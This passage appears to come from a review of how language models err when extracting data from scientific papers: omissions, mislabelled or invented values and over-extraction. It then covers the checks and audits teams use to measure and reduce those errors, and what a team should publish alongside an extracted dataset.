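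Results on the same questions also suggest why models leave things out. A human reader had found 13 contradictions in the papers. Given the full text, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The models could evidently recognise most of the contradictions but missed them in the full text. This comparison probably overstates the effect of length, because selecting the relevant passages also shows the models where to look.

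### Which error to expect

The table gives the error that is most likely to lead under different conditions.

| Conditions | Leading error |
|---|---|
| Weak older model, such as Llama 2 13B, with few checks | False records, both misread and invented |
| Small open-weight model from 2024 or later | Omission |
| Strong model with a simple prompt and PDFs | Omission |
| Strong model in a pipeline with several parsers and retries | Over-extraction, or omission if the parsers lose whole tables |
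| Strong model with a whole relevant paper and an expert's prompt | Mislabelled conditions and unrequested records |
| Long strings that the model must copy exactly | Distorted copies |

The fifth row is closest to how a careful team would work today. In Romanov and colleagues' calcium study, GPT-5.5 missed almost no rows, so most of its errors were wrong values and unrequested rows. In Shakya and colleagues' mineral study, GPT-5.6 Sol also produced many more extra records than it missed, though Claude Fable 5 produced about as many extra records as it missed.

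A model may still invent a value when it learned a likely one in training, as with the well-known constants in Sharma's audit. This is most likely for fields that many papers leave out, because the model then has nothing to copy.

### What each error does to a database

Omissions matter most for a survey, because they are seldom spread evenly and so can distort it. Branco and colleagues used ARETE with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o to collect records of spiders, and checked the results for 50 species by hand. Precision was 84.0% and recall 60.7%, or about 3.4 missed records for every false one. Three papers, less than 5% of the sample, accounted for 51.5% of the missed records. If such papers are mostly old and badly scanned, the database will have gaps for the places and periods they cover.

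A mislabelled value usually does more damage per record than a hallucinated one, because a text search won't expose the error. A hallucinated number is easier to catch because it often doesn't appear in the text, but if it is missed, the record contains a value with no source.

Over-extraction mainly adds sorting time, but it becomes a problem for the analysis when the extra records are values quoted from earlier papers. If ten papers quote the same measurement, the database may appear to contain ten independent measurements that agree perfectly.

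How much an error matters also depends on the calculation. Conservation biologists often measure a species' range as the area of the smallest polygon, without inward corners, that encloses all its recorded locations. Missing a location inside the polygon doesn't change the range, but adding a false one far outside can make it many times larger. If errors were independent, a species with ten extracted records would have an 83% chance of at least one false record at a precision of 84%.

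Branco and colleagues found that ARETE's records increased the known range of 22 spider species by a factor of about 1,950 on average, compared with GBIF, a public database of species records. For nine species, the increase was enough to change the threat category. Many of the new locations are probably real, and a few species with tiny ranges in GBIF could account for most of the average. But a false location would also increase a species' known range and could make a rare spider look safe. ARETE can flag locations suspiciously far from the others, and the user decides whether to remove them.

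## Checking the output and deciding whether it can be used

A team can run several checks before it uses a dataset, including flagging suspicious locations, as ARETE does. Each check catches only some errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Broken files, missing or misnamed fields | Wrong values in the right format |
| Range and unit rules | Impossible values | Plausible wrong values |
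| Required source quotation | Invented values | Omissions and many mislabelled values |
| Repeated runs of one model | Answers that vary | Errors the model makes every time |
| Votes among different models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors the models share |
| Second search for missed items | Omissions | Wrong values, and items that both searches miss |
| Expert review | Any error, if the expert reads the whole paper | Slips and differences of interpretation |

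The cold-spray project *HUGO-CS* combined several of these methods. After OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini extracted the experiments, a program checked for unreadable files and for missing or unexpected fields. It could repair small mistakes, such as "Laser_PWR_Value" in place of "Laser_Power_Value". People relabelled the papers whose output it could not repair.

The program then flagged physically unreasonable values, such as a porosity near 100%. It also flagged values more than three standard deviations from the average of the whole dataset, and records unusually far from others for the same class of alloy. Some flagged values matched their source papers. Checking an outlier against its source is therefore better than deleting it, especially as the most interesting genuine results may be outliers.

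Like ArticleMiner's validity checks, these rules miss a plausible value attached to the wrong sample or condition. Chen, Xu and Cheng (2026), in *From unstructured to structured*, call this the "most insidious error". They suggest comparing records for the same material and having a person check any large differences. This works only if the database has several records for the material, and real differences between samples will cause false alarms.

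### What a quotation can prove

If the model has to supply a quotation with each value, a program can check that the quotation is in the paper and that the value is in the quotation. An invented bandgap of 1.9 eV, for example, will usually fail one of these checks.

Checking quotations doesn't catch omitted records, which have no quotation, and it can miss mislabelled values. Suppose a paper says, "The gap was 1.9 eV before annealing and 2.3 eV after." If the model assigns 2.3 eV to the unannealed film, the record still passes both tests. A person reading the quotation would notice this error, but only because the same sentence gives the condition. If the material is named elsewhere in the paper, even a careful reader of the quotation may not notice that the model has recorded the wrong name.

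In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter check on reports of prostate cancer trials. A separate model call read the cited page and answered the question itself before comparing its answer with the extracted value. Answering first matters because the extracted number may appear on the page but answer a different question. The second reading reproduced 98.9% of the values, but the finished tables were only 91.7% accurate, so most of the remaining errors must have passed the check or been in cells that the system left empty.

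Deleting every value that fails such a check risks losing correct ones. In a version of EviSearch that did so, 53% of the deleted values were correct. Ahuja and colleagues instead kept values that failed, marked them as unconfirmed and sent them to a reviewer.

Searching the paper for the model's quotations also produces false alarms. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of the quotations failed to match the parsed paper at a similarity threshold of 80%. Excluding quotations from tables and figures, which the parser and the extracting model had often written out differently, lowered the failure rate to 1.4%. In Sharma's audit, the program could find even the small model's supporting sentences in the paper 93.3% of the time.

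### Filtering DNA probes

Automatic filters can reject most of a model's output. In *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, each DNA probe had to pass three filters. The first checked that the record fitted the schema, and the second that the sequence contained only permitted characters and patterns. The third required at least 90% of the sequence to be verifiable in the article. Of about 1,500 extracted sequences, 210 passed the first two filters, and the third removed only two of these, leaving 208.

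The researchers' finding that most hallucinations were near copies is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that models return either correct sequences or nonsense. A probe with one wrong letter would normally pass the character filter, because it still contains only A, C, G and T. If such copies had been common in the final run, the third filter should have rejected more sequences.

The third filter may have been loose enough to let near copies through, or many copies may have been too garbled to pass the character filter. The paper does not include the number of sequences that failed for each reason, so the conflict remains unresolved.

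The researchers estimate that matching rejected sequences to real ones in the article could raise extraction efficiency to about 82%, so rejected records are worth keeping. For data that must be exact, such as DNA sequences, requiring a perfect match after removing spaces and line breaks would also be safer.

### Repeated runs and votes

Running the same prompt several times shows which answers are unstable. Romanov and colleagues tested this on ten papers about brain organoids, small clusters of lab-grown tissue that resemble parts of the brain. Seven models each answered yes or no, five times per criterion, to whether each paper met 23 reporting criteria, such as stating how many organoids the researchers sampled from each batch.

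Two scientists with PhD-level training judged the same papers and agreed on 79.1% of the answers. The table compares only the answers they agreed on with the models' majority answers.

| Split among a model's five answers | Majority answer matched the scientists |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 93.2% |
| 4 to 1 | 65.0% |
| 3 to 2 | 55.2% |

With only two possible answers, 55.2% is little better than chance. Even one dissenting answer was a strong sign of a possible error, so it makes sense to have a person check every split vote. The exact percentages are less certain, because they cover all answers according to the text but only "yes" answers according to a caption.

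Unanimous answers can still be wrong, and repeating the extraction does not reveal these errors. About 7% of the unanimous answers differed from the scientists' answers, and in the calcium study, 4.4% of the values were wrong in all five runs.

Combining answers from different models worked better than repeating one model. A majority vote of five different models matched the scientists in 93.3% of cases, compared with 89.2% for five runs of a single model. A vote of three different models reached 92.1%. The five-model vote's advantage of about four points is modest, equal to seven or eight of the roughly 180 answers on which the scientists agreed. It also only slightly outperformed five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, which reached 91.8%.

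Repeated runs help most when a model's answers vary from run to run. On the calcium papers, Kimi K2.6 got an average of 82.5% of the values right per run, but it got 89.0% right in at least three of its five runs. For Gemini, the two figures were almost identical (91.4% and 91.2%).

Asking a model to reconsider an answer differs from running it again from the start, and may not change the answer. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) tested a model that chose papers for eight reviews of drug research. The model was uncertain about 22.2% of the papers on average. When the software asked it about these again with extra information, the model never changed a decision.

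### Two models in medical reviews

Medical reviewers traditionally have two people extract the same data separately and resolve their differences. Several teams have tried the same with models. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) describes an early test with GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the two models agreed, 94% of their answers were correct, and hallucinations fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. When they disagreed, each critiqued the other's answer, and the answers they then agreed on were correct only 76% of the time. *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM* also cites the 76% figure.

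Other researchers paired a model with a person. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between GPT-4o and human reviewers, with errors in 5.2% of the extracted data. According to Gong and colleagues, these errors were outcome values that the model made up instead of reporting as missing. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports an accuracy of about 75% with o3 and describes the extraction of numbers as inadequate. These models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

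A newer pair of models did better but often failed on the same fields. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on eight papers about repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per paper and 384 in total. Both models were fully correct in 315 fields, partly correct in 28 and wrong in 15. They received different grades in the other 26.

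Both models failed, at least partly, in 43 fields, while one did better than the other in 26. Someone who checked only the fields where the models disagreed could miss many of the 43, although some would have shown up as disagreements because two wrong answers can differ.

Vivekanantha and colleagues also report that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of the fields, but their own breakdown adds up to 339 of 384 fields, or 88.3%.

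### Errors that models share

Voting among models works best when their errors are independent, but models often learn from similar data and make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing the most accurate models for a vote may therefore make their mistakes harder to detect.

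Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in ten models that judged other models' answers. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Ten models that agree provide about as much evidence as three or four independent ones. This estimate comes from judging tasks, so the correlation between models could be higher or lower for data extraction.

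Voting across models can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models answered from memory, so this is only indirect evidence about extraction, where models are given the paper. Still, the result suggests that a team should compare any vote with its best model before paying for the extra runs.

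*OpenExtract* (2026) compared data that models and people extracted from ten health papers. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.925 between the two researchers, but 0.763 and 0.784 between one researcher and the two larger models. The models tended to agree more with each other than with the people. The researchers had discussed how to interpret the fields, and the prompt left out some of that discussion. If every model fills a gap in the instructions in the same way, they will agree on an answer that the researchers did not want.

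Disagreement is still useful for deciding what to review first. Ahuja and colleagues used two versions of the same open-weight model, one that received the whole paper and one that searched for relevant pages. Together, the cells where the two disagreed and the values that the second reading had not confirmed made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Correcting all of these errors would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random would raise it to 93.0%.

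The other 60% of the errors were in cells that had not been flagged, and many of those cells were empty. When Ahuja and colleagues added the cells that both versions had left blank to the review, estimated accuracy rose to 98.0%, but a person would have had to check 63.4% of the table. Two models leaving a cell blank is weak evidence that the paper lacks the value.

### Looking for missed records

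A second search can target omissions. *HUGO-CS* used a separate prompt to have the model count the experiments in a paper without extracting their results. If the model counted eight experiments but had extracted only three, five records were probably missing. The team sent people the papers with the largest gaps, giving extra weight to rarely reported properties such as yield strength.

Counting the experiments is easier than filling in 144 fields for each one. It can also reveal experiments whose results appear only in graphs, because the methods section often describes them. But a count does not identify which records are missing, and the check fails if the model misunderstands the experimental design both when counting and when extracting the data.

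Another option is to extract the records twice in different ways and combine the results. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) describes doing this with a 1921 directory of doctors, where one pass read the OCR text and the other read the page images. Adding the names that only the text pass had found raised recall from 92.8% to 94.1% and lowered precision from 94.8% to 94.1%. Combining passes will usually involve this trade-off, because the second pass adds false records as well as real ones.

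### Auditing a sample

After these checks, the team needs to estimate how many errors remain. The simplest way is to draw records at random and have an expert compare every field with the paper. The team should decide beforehand what counts as correct, for example whether "0.7" is acceptable for "about 0.7".

Suppose 90 of 100 sampled records are correct. The estimated precision is 90%, but another sample would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of plausible values. With *p* as the share correct, *n* as the sample size and 1.96 as the multiplier for 95% confidence, its centre is

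(*p* + 1.96² / 2*n*) / (1 + 1.96² / *n*) = (0.900 + 0.019) / 1.038 = 0.885

and the distance from the centre to either end is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + 1.96² / 4*n*²) / (1 + 1.96² / *n*) = 0.060

The 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so a team that needs a precision of at least 90% cannot conclude from this audit that it has reached that level. With 360 correct records out of 400, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 93%, so checking four times as many records roughly halves its width.

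Real audits often cover about 120 records. *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports that 101 of 120 randomly chosen records were fully correct, or 84.2%, with a Wilson interval of about 77% to 90%. All 120 values were matched to the right sample. The errors were in the name of the property (11 records), the value (7) and the unit (7), and some records contained more than one.

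#### Records from the same paper

The Wilson calculation assumes that the records are independent. Records from the same paper are not, because one misread table header can make every row wrong, and the rows of a clear table can all be easy to extract. If the 100 records come from ten papers, the audit mostly shows how well the model handled those ten papers.

The formula for correlated judges also works here. Assume that each of the ten papers supplies ten records and that the correlation between errors in the same paper is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration:

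100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27

The sample then provides only as much information as about 27 independent records, and the interval widens to 73–97%. Spreading the sample over as many papers as possible largely avoids this. If the team draws one record per paper, it needs to give more weight to papers with many records, or the estimate will not apply to the whole database.

#### Measuring recall

A sample of extracted records leaves out the records the model missed, so it can't be used to measure recall. Instead, the team has to choose papers at random, including some from which the model extracted nothing. An expert then reads each paper in full, with its supplementary files, and lists every record before looking at the model's output.

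*HUGO-CS* did this for 20 papers that its automatic checks had not flagged. A program paired the 80 experiments in these papers one to one with the experiments that the model had extracted. At the project's average of 91 minutes per paper, labelling these 20 would take about 30 hours. The audit does not cover relevant papers that the original keyword search missed.

Expert labels also contain errors. Ahuja and colleagues found that 0.8% of their clinicians' reference values contradicted the cited page. They also cite a large audit of meta-analyses in which the data extraction could not be reproduced for 17% of the trials.

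Some disagreements are caused by faulty definitions. In the organoid study, seven of the 23 criteria accounted for two thirds of the disagreements between the scientists. Rewriting those criteria would probably help more than adding a third reviewer.

### How accurate the data need to be

*A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (Bassan, Amberg and colleagues, 2026) defines validation as finding out whether a model works reliably and suits its intended purpose. The same dataset can therefore be good enough for one use and unsafe for another. The table gives rough targets for three uses, based on judgement rather than published standards.

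| Use | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reading list | Moderate: 50% may be enough | Very high: at least 95% of relevant papers |
| Meta-analysis | Close to 100% for every value in the calculation | Close to 100% of eligible studies |
| Training set | High: at least 95%, and higher for extreme values | Moderate, if the gaps are not systematic |

In a reading list, a false entry does little harm because the reader can open the paper and discard it. Missing a relevant paper is worse because nobody will know to look for it. In one *SciLitBench* test, a model extracted every field correctly from only 4 of 33 papers, but the early screening had kept most of the relevant papers. That system was therefore much closer to being good enough for a reading list than for a database built without human review.

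The rejected papers are worth checking too. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) rescreened 2,497 papers that a model had rejected, using the same process, and recovered 25 relevant ones. A random audit of 150 of the papers rejected twice led to another 12. These 37 papers made up about 6% of the 580 in the collection at that stage.

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies, often only a few, into one estimate, so a single error can change the conclusion. If ten studies each report an effect of 0.30 and the model extracts one of them as 3.0, the simple average rises to 0.57. Gong and colleagues warn that made-up outcome values would directly distort such estimates.

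Missing studies also matter, especially if the model tends to miss a particular kind, such as older papers or those with small effects. A person should check every value that enters the calculation, which is usually feasible because there are so few. Exact counts and totals across many papers require just as much care.

In a dataset used to train a predictive model, a blank is often better than a doubtful value. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) points out that errors are most harmful in inverse design, where a program searches for the material with the best predicted property. Suppose 20 of 10,000 bandgaps are 1,000 times too large because the language model wrote eV instead of meV. Only 0.2% of the records are wrong, but a search for the widest bandgap would find those 20 first.

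Researchers should check the records they set aside for testing more thoroughly than the rest. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* notes that wrong labels in machine-learning test sets have changed which model ranked best.

Removing bad data can also increase the amount of useful data. *VERDICT* (2026) describes software that identifies molecules from drawings in papers. It reports extracting data from the same 100 articles twice, first with an older set of molecule labels and then with a smaller, cleaner one. The number of records fell from 3,931 to 3,112, but the number of distinct molecules rose from 1,698 to 2,552, because faulty identifiers had merged unrelated molecules. The total number of records is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's value.

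### What to publish with the dataset

Other researchers can judge whether a dataset suits their purpose only if they know how the team made it. A useful release would include:

- the schema, the full prompts, and the names, versions and settings of the models and parser
- a list of every paper processed, including those that produced no records
- a source link and supporting quotation for each record
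- a label showing whether a model or a person produced each record, and whether anyone checked it
- the original wording and units next to the standardised ones
- the rejected records, with the reason for each rejection
- the audited sample, with separate figures for precision and recall and their margins of error.

The *HUGO-CS* release marks 1,765 of its 4,383 experiments as hand-labelled, so a cautious user can leave out the rest. Its standardised version records "≥1%" as 1% and "1–5%" as the average, 3%. The original values are available separately for anyone who needs to know whether a number was only a lower limit.

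Bassan and colleagues stress the importance of reporting prompts, and Romanov and colleagues published their prompts with the raw and curated data. EviSearch records which version of its written guidance applied to each run, so a user can trace an odd value back to the instructions used.

Each label also needs a record of how it was decided. *A Stateful Research Information Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery* (2026) shows whether each final label came from agreement between two models or from a human decision, and states that this agreement does not measure correctness. *LitXBench* (2026) treats even hand-extracted values as untrustworthy unless others can check them.

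Schmidt and colleagues reviewed 117 publications on clinical data extraction and found that data were available for 45% and code for 42%. They also found that results had become less reproducible since researchers began using large language models.
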